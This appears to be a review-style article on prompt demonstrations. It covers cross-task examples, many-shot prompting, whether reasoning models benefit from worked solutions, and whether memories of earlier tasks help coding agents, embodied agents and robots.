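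Gabouj and colleagues trained the generator only on maths, but when Qwen2.5-14B answered the questions, the generator's demonstrations beat retrieved ones on physics, chemistry and computer science as well as on maths. This is a kind of transfer between tasks, but unlike a method that reuses old examples, the generator reads the query before it writes. It may therefore partly solve the problem and pass the method on in its examples, which makes it hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from better demonstrations and how much from a second model's work.

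Chung and colleagues found that a model's own solutions made better demonstrations than solutions from the dataset or a stronger model, even when some of its own reached the wrong answer. Correctness therefore doesn't guarantee that a demonstration is useful, and it isn't always necessary. The researchers suggest that a model can more easily follow reasoning in its own style. The advantage was smaller for stronger models, which could make better use of the dataset's solutions.

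### Learning from corrected mistakes

People often learn from their mistakes, and *Corrective In-Context Learning* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) tested whether a model's own mistakes make especially useful demonstrations. The tests covered 17 text classification datasets and four open models of 6 to 8 billion weights. Each of the eight demonstrations contained a text, the model's first prediction of its label, and the correct label. For "My soup arrived cold", the model might first have predicted "Positive", and the demonstration would show that prediction followed by the correct label, "Negative". The query also included the model's first prediction, which the model could keep or change.

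The corrections made the models less accurate. When none of the eight predictions needed correcting, the method did about as well as ordinary demonstrations. It did significantly worse when a quarter of the predictions needed correcting, and accuracy kept falling as that share rose to 100%. Preliminary tests with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave similar results.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense concluded that the corrections confuse the model about the task. The prompts also suggest a simpler explanation. If the first prediction is wrong in every demonstration, the obvious rule is to change it. On a task with two labels, a model whose first predictions are right 80% of the time would be right only 20% of the time if it followed this rule. Each correction is accurate, but together they greatly exaggerate how often the model makes mistakes. The experiment doesn't show which explanation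 is right.

Difficult examples did not help in ordinary prompts either. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense took texts that the model had misclassified and used them as normal demonstrations, without showing the model's mistakes. Accuracy stayed about the same or fell slightly.

Turning mistakes into written advice may work better, but the evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues tested three methods in which a language model uses earlier attempts to write instructions or lessons for future prompts. The best of the three beat the better of two simple baselines (step-by-step prompting and three worked solutions) by a statistically significant margin in only 5 of 15 combinations of model and task. The methods helped less when the model made many different kinds of mistakes.

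### How many demonstrations?

More demonstrations give a model more evidence against what it learned in training. In He and colleagues' idealised classifier, the estimated centre of the positive class is

θ̂ = (σ²θ_M + σ_M² Σxᵢ) / (σ² + nσ_M²).

θ_M is the centre that the model expects from training, and the sum is over the n positive demonstrations. σ² is the spread of inputs within a class, and σ_M² is how much the centre varied between prompts in training. Suppose the model expects a centre of 1, the demonstrations average −1, σ² is 1 and σ_M² is 0.25. After two positive demonstrations the estimate is still 0.33. Four bring it to zero, and 16 bring it to −0.6. A handful of examples may therefore be too few to change the model's mind, however clear they are.

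Newer models accept much longer prompts, so a prompt can include hundreds of demonstrations. In 2024 Agarwal and colleagues found large improvements from this approach, called many-shot prompting. *AdapShot* (2026) reports that Bertsch and colleagues later found that accuracy kept rising with more examples, particularly on tasks with many labels, and that the order of the examples mattered less. With 77 labels, for example, a prompt needs at least 77 demonstrations to show each label once.

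The gains from adding examples depend on whether the model needs only a few of them or all of them. *AdapShot* describes work by Zou and colleagues, who distinguished tasks where a model can look up similar examples from tasks where it must learn from the whole set. Models handled 64,000 tokens on the look-up tasks, but some already did worse at 16,000 tokens on tasks that required the whole set.

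#### Many worked solutions

Worked solutions are a harder test, because they are long and a model has to follow their reasoning. Chung and colleagues used up to 128 of them. Adding more gave unstable results for ordinary instruction-tuned models, and even Llama-3.3 70B sometimes lost accuracy on maths, but the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 improved consistently.

Other reasoning models had less regular results than this contrast suggests:

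| Task and model | 16 solutions | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry, Qwen3-14B | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
| Geometry, GPT-5.2 | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| Detective stories, Qwen3-14B | 76.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
| Detective stories, GPT-5.2 | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |

Increasing the number of solutions in the prompt from 16 to 128 helped Qwen3-14B on geometry but made no difference for GPT-5.2. On detective stories, the increase helped GPT-5.2 but not Qwen3-14B. Because the comparisons start from 16 solutions, they do not show whether any of the prompts beat zero-shot.

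Only part of the benefit of many solutions comes from their reasoning. In one test on geometry, Chung and colleagues kept all the questions and answers but gave every demonstration the same reasoning, copied from the first. Qwen3-8B's score still rose from 57.6% with 16 demonstrations to 65.8% with 128, compared with 67.0% when each demonstration had its own reasoning. Qwen3-14B kept about half of its gain. The models also gained a good deal from something else, perhaps the answers or the range of questions.

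#### When longer prompts hurt

Gains from adding demonstrations usually level off and sometimes reverse. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) reports that, for translation into languages with little training data, improvement mostly stopped after about 16,000 to 65,000 tokens of demonstrations. After that, translations got worse for some combinations of model and text. One possible reason is that the model spreads its attention over too many examples.

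Some models get worse as demonstrations are added, long before their prompts are full. *LiFT* (2026) reports that an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 14 billion weights had a macro F1 of 0.17 on Reddit data with one demonstration, but only 0.06 to 0.07 with five to nine. The same kind of model, trained with a method meant to improve in-context learning, rose from 0.26 with no demonstrations to between 0.38 and 0.39, so the right training could prevent the decline.

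*CL-bench* (2026), a test of learning from new material in the prompt, found a steeper fall in performance as the material got longer. Most models solved about 25% to 35% of tasks when the material was under 4,000 tokens, but only 5% to 10% when it was over 32,000. GPT-5.1 did best on the longest material, solving 16.2% of tasks. However, longer material usually contains more to learn, so these tasks may be harder for reasons other than length. The results suggest caution about long prompts in general, but they are weaker evidence about adding demonstrations of one fixed task.

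### Which properties predict usefulness across models?

In classification, different models seem to benefit from much the same demonstrations. Wen and colleagues trained their editor only on feedback from Llama-3-8B, but it beat similarity selection in 35 of 36 tests with three Qwen models. It also helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 0.3 to 4.4 points on two classification tasks that the editor had not been trained on. Selecting demonstrations by their similarity to the query is a good starting point for such tasks because it tends to find the right label, whichever model is used.

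Their editor did not work as well on mathematics. It changed average accuracy on school maths problems by less than a point, and on a set of algebra questions it had not been trained on, it lowered accuracy by 0.8 points for one model and 1.9 for another. For reasoning tasks, a shared method probably predicts a demonstration's usefulness better than a shared topic does. The evidence is mostly indirect, since these studies did not vary the method while holding the topic fixed.

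The correctness, difficulty and number of demonstrations are by themselves poor predictors of whether they help. A correct example can teach the wrong pattern, a hard one may add nothing, and the best number varies with model and task. The same order rarely suits every model, although avoiding abrupt changes between worked solutions helped both models in Chung and colleagues' controlled test. Large models were often less sensitive to misleading examples, but Gemma-4 31B still did slightly worse on hard logic problems with ordinary, correct demonstrations than with none.

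The surest way to find out whether demonstrations help is to test the prompt with and without them on a few dozen labelled queries, using the model that will do the task. This test is harder for people who borrow demonstrations from another task because they have no labelled examples of their own. Selection methods are also least proven for borrowed demonstrations, because nearly all the experiments behind these methods drew the demonstrations and queries from the same task.

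## Do reasoning models still gain from worked examples?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues introduced demonstrations that contain a chain of thought. Kojima and colleagues found the same year that the instruction "Let's think step by step" could produce similar reasoning without demonstrations, but few-shot chain of thought still became the usual way to test models on mathematics and other reasoning problems. Reasoning models write out their steps without demonstrations or that instruction, and some of their developers have advised users to leave out examples.

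### Why developers advised against demonstrations

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 largely by reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an early version that was rewarded only for correct answers in the right format. The researchers gave it no human reasoning to imitate because they suspected that human methods would limit it. During training, its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The paper also reports that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" R1's performance, and it recommends describing the problem and the output format without examples. It does not give the size of the loss or name the tasks where the researchers saw it.

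OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide to models such as o3 and o4-mini, gives milder advice. It discourages telling these models to "think step by step", since they already do so, but allows examples, advising users to "Try zero shot first, then few shot if needed". Examples may help when the output has to meet complex requirements, but can cause poor results if they don't closely match the instructions.

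### Strong models and the answer format

Demonstrations may help a model less if it already reasons well. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this on GSM8K, which has 1,319 school word problems, and MATH, which has 5,000 harder competition problems. They used instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, LLaMA3, Gemma2 and Ministral families, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, and two older models, LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B. None is a reasoning model like R1, but every prompt included instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.

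Cheng and colleagues first found a flaw in the usual scoring. Common evaluation programs take the last number in a model's response to a GSM8K problem as its answer. If a model puts 18 in the box and then adds that this is 2 more than last week, the program records 2. Demonstrations that end with "So the answer is 18" prevent this error. In one test, the researchers replaced the questions and reasoning in the demonstrations with "xxx" but kept the phrase "So the answer is". Accuracy was still higher than with no demonstrations.

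Once the scoring program read the boxed answer, demonstrations no longer gave strong models a clear advantage. Cheng and colleagues tried seven ways of choosing eight demonstrations, including random choice, similarity to the query and methods that favour complex or varied examples. Accuracy was usually about the same as zero-shot or lower. When they varied the number of demonstrations for two Qwen2.5 models, the occasional gains on GSM8K were around 0.2 percentage points, or about three questions, and nearly every few-shot prompt did worse than zero-shot on MATH.

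Demonstrations still clearly raised the accuracy of weaker models (LLaMA3.2-1B, LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B), even with the corrected scoring. Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without them, although it is much smaller than the two 7B models, so a model's training seems to matter more here than its size. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models were trained on so much step-by-step reasoning that they no longer need examples of it in the prompt.

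Improving the worked examples made little difference. Examples with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 or the large model Qwen2.5-Max generally worked better than ordinary ones, but only sometimes better than no examples. Replacing half of the tokens in the demonstrations with "XXX" barely changed accuracy in most tests. Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore the examples.

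On GSM8K, demonstrations changed which problems LLaMA3.1-8B solved but had almost no effect on its overall accuracy. The model made 183 errors with no demonstrations and 182 with eight, but only 91 of the errors were the same. The demonstrations corrected 92 wrong answers and made 91 correct answers wrong.

### Closely matched solutions that lower accuracy

Demonstrations can make reasoning models perform worse. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gave such models reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 for problems similar to the one they had to solve, which a search program picked from a collection of 114,000 solved problems. It tested three Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion weights and two models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, that had learned to reason by imitating R1. The test questions came from AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

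All five models did worse with demonstrations than without, on both tests. The table shows the range of losses in percentage points.

| Test | One demonstration | Three demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | about 6 to 16 | up to 35 |
| GPQA Diamond | 1 to 5 | 4 to 8 |

The 32B model also lost accuracy, so the harm was not limited to very small models. Two of the models had been trained on R1's reasoning, and the demonstrations were in that same style, so an unfamiliar style can't explain their losses.

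The length of the demonstrations may explain part of the loss. For AIME, a worked solution and its answer averaged about 6,900 tokens, so three of them totaled nearly 21,000. The models could handle at most about 32,000 tokens, including their own reasoning, and some may have reached that limit on hard problems. The GPQA demonstrations were less than half as long, and the losses were smaller. A test with unrelated text of the same length would show how much of the harm comes from length alone.

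### Copying and missed strategies

Wang and colleagues divide a reasoning model's work into two stages. The model first writes its reasoning z and then gives an answer y, and the demonstrations D can affect both:

p(z, y | x, D) = p(z | x, D) · p(y | x, z, D).

In one experiment, a model reasoned with a demonstration in the prompt, but the demonstration was removed before the model answered so that it could not directly affect that step. The model answered from the question and its own reasoning. Accuracy was higher than when the demonstration stayed in the prompt throughout, but still below zero-shot accuracy. At least some of the loss in accuracy must therefore occur while the model is reasoning.

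Wang and colleagues propose two causes. The first is that the model treats a similar-looking problem as the same problem and copies steps from its solution. In their main example, the demonstration uses the digits 1 to 8 to make two four-digit numbers that are as close together as possible. Its solution splits the digits into two groups that each sum to about 18. The target question concerns eight-digit numbers that use the same digits and are divisible by 22. The model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each sum to 18. Wang and colleagues count this as a mistake copied from the demonstration. They say the model should have used the rules for divisibility by 22, which require the last digit to be even and the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11.

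But the model's conclusion is correct. The digits add up to 36, so the difference between the two sums must be even, which leaves 0, 22 or a larger multiple of 22. A difference of 22 would require sums of 29 and 7, but four different digits add up to at least 10. Both sums must therefore be 18. The model may have copied the number without deriving it, but this step can't have made its answer wrong. It could still get the answer wrong by omitting the condition that the last digit must be even.

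The second cause is that the model fails to extract a useful strategy or to apply it properly. In one case, the demonstration turns a rule about neighbours into a list of forbidden pairs. The target question has 16 chairs in a row, and no chosen chair may have chosen chairs on both sides. The same strategy would produce a list of forbidden groups of three adjacent chairs. Instead, the model ruled out any two adjacent chairs, which is much stricter than required. This mistake also looks like copying, so the two causes are hard to separate.

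In a clearer case, from physics, the demonstration calculates how far a particle travels before it decays. It finds the particle's lifetime at rest, then its longer lifetime when moving close to the speed of light, and finally the distance. The target question required the same three steps, but the model skipped the second and got a distance that was too short. Wang and colleagues support both causes with individual cases like these, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the overall loss.

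### Extracting the insight first

Their remedy, Insight-to-Solve, keeps the worked solution away from the model while it solves the new problem. It has three steps:

1. The model reads the old and new questions and lists what they have in common and how they differ, without solving either.
2. It reads the worked solution and, guided by the comparison, writes down only the strategies that could help with the new question.
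3. It solves the new question with the comparison and these insights in the prompt, but without the worked solution.

In the chairs problem, the comparison should show that one question forbids pairs and the other forbids groups of three. The insight would be to list the forbidden patterns before counting. The old question stays in the final prompt, so its wording could still mislead the model, but the model can no longer copy the old solution. Some AI agents store similar insights in memory and use them in later tasks.

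An extended version adds as many as three rounds of refinement. In each round, the model suggests possible errors in its reasoning and ways to check for them, reviews the suggestions, and uses the best one to revise its work.

The table compares both versions against zero-shot prompting and majority voting, in which the model answers each question several times without demonstrations and its most common answer is used. Figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over five runs.

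| Test and model | Zero-shot | Insight-to-Solve | Vote of 3 | With refinement | Vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, R1-distilled 7B | 42.0 | 48.0 | 46.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME, R1-distilled 14B | 50.0 | 54.0 | 51.3 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| AIME, Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 41.3 | 39.3 | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| GPQA, R1-distilled 7B | 51.3 | 53.3 | 53.1 | 55.2 | 55.7 |
| GPQA, R1-distilled 14B | 59.5 | 59.6 | 59.5 | 63.0 | 60.3 |
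| GPQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 39.0 | 40.3 | 40.1 | 42.4 | 41.9 |

Insight-to-Solve beat zero-shot prompting in every row, so the kind of demonstration that had lowered accuracy no longer lowered it. But the table does not show that the demonstrations caused the gains. On GPQA, the basic method beat a vote among three answers by at most 0.2 points, which is less than one question. The refined version did slightly worse than a vote among 32 answers on AIME, and slightly better on GPQA for two of the three models. Much of the benefit may come from using more computation on each question. Running the same steps with an unrelated demonstration would help separate that effect from the effect of the demonstrations.

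The refined scores are also somewhat inflated, because each is the best result from up to three rounds. Qwen3-1.7B scored 42.7% on AIME after one round and 40.7% after two, and a user would not know in advance when to stop.

Voting requires answers that can be matched exactly, so Insight-to-Solve may be more useful for open-ended questions. On a set of general questions, its refined version raised the 14B model's score from 57.7% to 68.4% but lowered the 7B model's from 51.3% to 49.3%. GPT-4.1 wrote the reference answers for this test and judged the responses, so the scores partly measure agreement with GPT-4.1.

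### How far the AIME result goes

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. A loss of 35 points is more than ten problems and unlikely to be chance, but a loss of 6 points is about two problems and could be. Insight-to-Solve raised the score of o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by 2.7 points, which is less than one problem. Averaging five runs reduces the effect of luck in any single run, but all five used the same 30 problems. The largest gain, from 34% to 48%, was for GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model.

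None of the open models had more than 32 billion parameters, and the evidence on larger ones is mixed. DeepSeek-R1 itself improved as Chung and colleagues added worked solutions, but they did not compare these results with its zero-shot performance. Matsutani and colleagues measured gains in newer closed models, but they turned the models' reasoning off or down and limited every response to 16 tokens, so their results are inconclusive.

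Examples can help DeepSeek-R1, so DeepSeek's statement that they consistently hurt it is too broad. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model's accuracy at sorting Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment rose from 76.8% with no examples to 91.3% with 30.

Examples can harm both reasoning and non-reasoning models. *Absurd World* (2026) tested logic problems set in worlds with altered rules. Few-shot prompts lowered the accuracy of an updated R1 from 100% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the rules. On one set of rules, they lowered the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which does not reason at length before answering, from 89% to 67%. Qwen2.5-72B still scored at least 97% on every set. The test dates from May 2026, but it used older models.

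Examples also helped in a medical test. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026), models including Qwen3-8B estimated patients' risk of Alzheimer's disease and related dementias. The score was the chance that a model ranked a patient with the disease above one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. Step-by-step reasoning averaged 0.563 without examples and 0.648 with them. Qwen3-8B mentioned neurological signs or delirium in 13% of cases without examples and in 80% with them.

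The demonstrations in the sentiment and medical tests probably supplied information that the question lacked. A model cannot tell from a review where the dataset's boundary between "positive" and "strongly positive" lies, or from a patient's history which details deserve the most weight. A competition problem, however, contains everything needed to solve it, so a strong reasoning model may have little to gain from another problem's solution and can still be misled by it.

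### Base models and the length of reasoning

Base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further to act as assistants, often gain more from demonstrations than instruction-tuned models do. *FewMMBench* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text, and found that examples raised some base models' scores by more than ten points but made little difference to instruction-tuned ones.

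For base models, the length of the reasoning in the examples also matters. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from Yandex released in November, tested several base models on MATH-500. Longer worked solutions generally raised accuracy, though the effect varied by model. On harder problems, Yandex found that demonstrations could restrict how long a model reasoned, so it tested AIME and other difficult competitions without demonstrations, leaving the length of the response up to the model.

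The Yandex researchers also ran a set of programming problems, LiveCodeBench, both ways. The table shows the percentage solved in a single attempt.

| Base model | One worked example | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| AliceAI 80B | 50.5 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 50.4 | 51.9 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 50.4 | 34.7 |

The example seems to have lowered AliceAI's score and greatly raised Nemotron's. AliceAI's pretraining ended with a stage of reasoning and agent tasks, which may be why it did well without an example. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 38.1% of the problems with an example, but its zero-shot scores were close to zero in every setting the researchers tried. These comparisons don't isolate the example's effect, because the zero-shot runs chose tokens with some randomness and the runs with an example did not.

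### What developers advise now

Developers' recent guides differ on demonstrations. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, recommends worked examples even when a model reasons before answering. Anthropic's earlier *Extended thinking tips* also recommended them but added that Claude might do better reasoning in its own way. Google Cloud's *Thinking prompting guide* recommends examples for Gemini's reasoning models, but its own samples are trivia questions with short answers, which mainly show a format. The prompting advice in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* does not mention demonstrations, but OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a general guide written around GPT-5.5, still teaches them with a review-labelling task.

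The companies give this advice without test results, so it is weak evidence about accuracy. Their guides also cover everyday uses, such as setting a tone or an output format, where examples can show what the user wants even if they don't improve the model's reasoning. For difficult problems, Anthropic suggests presenting each example as a problem, a method and an answer. This format is close to what Insight-to-Solve extracts from a worked solution, and much shorter than the thousands of tokens of reasoning in Wang and colleagues' original prompts.

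## Do records of earlier tasks help agents and robots with new ones?

A language model working as an agent issues a command, such as one to open a file or run a test, reads the result, and chooses the next command until the task is finished. Many agents save records of past tasks, and a search program adds the most relevant ones to the prompt for a new task. These records serve as demonstrations, and some of them show failed attempts.

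At step t, the agent chooses a command aₜ with probability

p(aₜ | M, x, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁),

where M is the set of retrieved memories, x is the new task, and each oᵢ is the result of command aᵢ. If M comes from other kinds of task, this is cross-task prompting. Mistakes can build up here in a way they can't in a single answer, because a badly chosen first command changes everything the agent sees afterwards.

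### Memories from other coding benchmarks

In April 2026, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, tested whether coding agents benefit from memories of other kinds of coding work. They had GPT-5-mini attempt tasks from six benchmarks and judge whether each attempt had succeeded. They then saved the attempts in four formats:

| Format | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Trajectory | The task, every command and every result |
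| Workflow | A goal and the few commands that mattered for it |
| Summary | A short description of the task and a paragraph on why the attempt succeeded or failed |
| Insight | A title, a description and a general lesson that leaves out file names and other details |

For each new task, a search by embedding similarity picked three memories from the other five benchmarks. The next table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-5-mini solved in at least one of three attempts. Kim and colleagues used at most 100 tasks per benchmark, and the smaller task counts are the ones that fit the reported scores.

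| Benchmark | Tasks | No memory | Trajectory | Workflow | Summary | Insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 100 | 91.0 | 94.0 | 92.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Aider Polyglot (exercises in several languages) | 100 | 47.0 | 49.0 | 47.0 | 46.0 | 47.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software) | 100 | 73.0 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 76.0 | 77.0 |
| TerminalBench2 (command-line work) | 89 | 31.5 | 27.0 | 34.8 | 37.1 | 36.0 |
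| ReplicationBench (astrophysics papers) | 90 | 11.1 | 12.2 | 11.1 | 13.3 | 18.9 |
| MLGym-Bench (machine-learning research) | 12 | 66.7 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 66.7 | 75.0 |
| All tasks | 491 | 52.3 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 54.6 | 56.0 |

Insights raised the number of solved tasks from 257 to 275, and trajectories raised it to 262. Some of the larger changes in the table come from very few tasks. The 8.3-point gain on MLGym-Bench comes from a single task, and trajectories lowered the number of solved tasks on TerminalBench2 from 28 to 24.

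Counting every attempt separately gives a steadier measure. By that count, trajectories lowered the success rate on TerminalBench2 only from 20.6% to 19.5%, or about three attempts out of 267. The overall gain from insights also shrinks, from 3.7 points to 1.9. These results are weak evidence for Kim and colleagues' conclusion that trajectories often cause negative transfer. The clearest gain is on ReplicationBench, where insights raised the success rate per attempt from 5.9% to 11.9%.

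Insights also raised the share of tasks solved in three attempts for two other models, from 54.2% to 56.8% for DeepSeek V3.2 and from 48.3% to 50.1% for Qwen3-Coder. The gains are small, but all three models improved.

Memories from other benchmarks helped more than memories from the same one. On three of the benchmarks, GPT-5-mini averaged 58.4% with no memory, 60.1% with ReasoningBank, which saves lessons from the benchmark being tested, and 63.0% with insights from other benchmarks. However, ReasoningBank had only 97 memories to choose from, while the mixed collection had 431, and Kim and colleagues found that larger collections worked better.

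### What carries over between coding tasks

Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 examine tasks that the agent solved only with the insights, to find out how they had helped. Specific algorithms accounted for 5.5% of the benefit. Most of it came from working habits, such as reading the code before editing it, making small changes, testing them, and following the required output format. In one case, an insight from a programming contest was to write a few quick tests. The agent followed this advice while fixing a bug in Django, a web framework, and solved a task it had failed without memory.

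Commands are riskier to reuse. One task was to write C++ functions that convert an age in seconds into years on different planets. The search retrieved a workflow from a task in the R language, in which the agent had written all its code into a single new file. The agent copied this pattern, overwrote the C++ project's existing files without checking how they were organised, and failed the task.

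An agent can also misapply a general lesson. One insight was to check that the necessary data and model files exist before starting a large experiment. An agent that was supposed to train five models for a navigation task took this as a reason to do a short trial run instead of the full training.

The comparison between formats doesn't isolate the effect of generality, because the search matched trajectories to the new task's description but matched the other formats to a plan the model had written. Kim and colleagues therefore also compared insights with one another, asking a language model to guess which task each one came from. The agent did only slightly better with insights that were harder to trace, averaging 53.4% with the hardest 30% and 52.3% with the easiest 30%.

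They also propose a mathematical model, in which a memory m has a general part z_inv and a task-specific part z_sp. Its usefulness for a new task x is proportional to

⟨e(x), z_inv(m)⟩ − ⟨e(x), z_sp(m)⟩,

where e(x) represents the new task and the angle brackets measure how closely two representations match. If the total size of a memory is fixed, making it more general always makes it more useful on average. But this follows almost directly from the assumption that specific details only mislead, which is not true of every task.

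Some systems keep the steps of a trajectory and remove the details. *Beyond Training* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a phone agent that stores templates with fixed steps and blanks to fill in. A template for booking a hotel might leave the city and dates blank. The templates raised the agent's success rate by up to 50.3%, depending on the model.

### Successful records that mislead

A record of a successful task can greatly harm an agent's performance on a new one if it contains outdated commands. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tested agents on 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The agents could draw on 252 records of successful attempts at other chores, ten at a time. The table gives the percentage of tasks that two sizes of Qwen2.5 completed.

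| Retrieved memory | 14B | 72B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 87.3 |
| Full trajectories | 20.1 | 69.4 |
| Trajectories cut to about 2,000 tokens | 23.1 | 80.6 |
| Full trajectories with updated commands | 82.1 | 88.1 |
| Updated commands only | 79.1 | 91.8 |

The trajectories came from an older version of the test that used a different command format. Updating 19 of 877 lines removed the harm for both models. Shortening the trajectories recovered only 3 points for the 14B model, so length alone explains little of its loss, though length seems to have mattered more for the 72B model. Full trajectories newly recorded in the current format raised the 14B model's score from 72.4% to 79.9%.

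Li and colleagues also found a case where the full record was better than an edited one. On a travel-planning benchmark, the 72B model produced acceptable plans 0.3% of the time without memories, 6.4% with a short list of constraints, and 11.3% with full records. A trip involves many linked decisions, and a summary may leave out how they fit together.

#### The same warehouse from a different starting point

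*MemTransfer* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a record is accurate but the situation has changed. A model controlled a simulated robot that had to find items in a warehouse, with 100 cases across ten types of task. Its memories came from expert demonstrations of these cases. Some tests started where the demonstration had started, others started somewhere new, and in some the researchers blocked an aisle. The table shows success rates in per cent.

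| Memory | Original start, one demonstration per case | New start, one | New start, four | New start, four, aisle blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent steps only | 15.2 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 10.0 |
| Full trajectory | 95.3 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 28.0 |
| Matching part of a trajectory | 100.0 | 51.7 | 66.0 | 37.0 |
| Summary of locations and routes | 43.0 | 44.3 | 44.0 | 17.3 |
| General navigation lessons | 15.0 | 19.7 | 17.0 | 4.3 |

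The robot earned its near-perfect scores at the original start mostly by repeating the expert's actions. At a new start, its scores with both kinds of trajectory memory fell by 48 to 49 points, while the summary helped about as much as before. The items were in the same places, but the robot had to reach them by a different route.

The warehouse robot did no better with general lessons than with no memory of earlier tasks, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found for coding. The best format for a memory depends on what the old and new tasks have in common. Coding projects differ in their files but benefit from the same working habits. The robot mainly needs to know where things are, and advice to approach items through accessible aisles does not include that information.

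Tang and colleagues also replaced two of the four demonstrations with records of other tasks, and success fell for both kinds of trajectory memory. Because this also removed two relevant demonstrations, it does not show that the other records did harm. When the other tasks passed through the same places as the correct route, the search picked their records more often, but average success was no lower than with records from elsewhere, possibly because a route down an aisle can be useful whatever the robot is looking for.

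### Learning from failures

Agents often fail, so lessons from their failures would be valuable. Reasoning models can benefit from insights they extract from worked solutions, but extracting them from failures is harder. The lesson-writing methods that Zhang and colleagues tested helped less when a model's failures were more varied (correlation −0.5). One sentence of advice can fix a model that keeps using the wrong output format, but a model that misreads one problem and makes an arithmetic mistake in the next has no obvious single lesson to learn.

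None of the methods significantly improved any of the three models' results on AppWorld, the study's one benchmark of long agent tasks. Using a larger model to analyse the failures increased existing gains but did not turn losses into gains. Some apparent successes had little to do with learning. On a test of following instructions, Gemma-4 E4B scored 6.9 points higher with one method than with ordinary step-by-step prompting, but it had scored another 1.2 points higher with the prompt that the method started from.

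#### Long sequences of tasks

A stricter test is whether lessons keep helping as an agent works through a long sequence of tasks. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) gave agents tasks they had already failed three times. The agents saved lessons only from failed attempts, but were not told whether an attempt had failed. The tests covered three ways of storing lessons, ten models and four simulated environments, including household chores and online shopping.

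The lessons helped agents solve some tasks when they retried them but rarely improved their performance on unseen tasks, and sometimes lowered it. Extending the sequence to 800 household tasks did not produce a lasting improvement. With one method, Qwen3.5-27B got worse at unseen tasks as it saved more lessons. With another, the smaller Qwen3.5-4B stopped improving.

Many of the lessons were wrong. In one set of household tests with Qwen3.5-27B, 46.5% of memory updates misidentified the cause of a failure, and 41.3% treated a harmful action as good practice. Some lessons also lost the conditions that limited when they applied. For example, an agent turned "go back before a new search" into "always go back from a results page".

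When Zhao and colleagues removed the wrong lessons and kept only those they had checked by hand, agents did better on the original tasks. But in four of five setups, the agents did no better on unseen tasks than agents with no memory. The correct lessons were too closely tied to the steps and conditions of the original task.

Agents that learned from successful attempts improved more on unseen tasks than agents that learned from failed ones. Seeing a full sequence of steps that works teaches an agent more than ruling out one approach. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the successes came from different and probably easier tasks, which the agent had solved three times out of three.

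An agent can also save lessons and still make similar mistakes later. In a 500-task run described in *DeepEdu-F* (2026), the agent saved lessons, but 115 of its 142 failures were followed by at least one related failure. There was no comparison run without lessons, so the lessons may still have prevented some mistakes.

#### When to show a lesson

Showing lessons only when they apply may help. *Sentry* (2026) reports that when lessons stay in the prompt throughout a task, irrelevant ones hurt more on average than relevant ones help. In one example, a shopping agent with recovery advice always in its prompt found a suitable item but kept comparing alternatives and never acted. The same set of lessons worked better when the agent saw them only after a failure.

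Another approach is to keep each lesson with the record it came from. In tests reported in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), agents that could look up the original record generally scored higher than agents that had only the lessons. The advantage was largest when an agent checked a record because it was stuck or doubted a lesson.

### Why robots depend on their demonstrations

A robot's policy is the program that turns camera images and other sensor readings into movements. Some policies can take a demonstration as input and perform the task it shows, with no change to their weights. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is useful with the example of a packing robot. The robot may already know how to pick up every part, and a demonstration shows it the packing order, which it can't work out from the scene in front of it.

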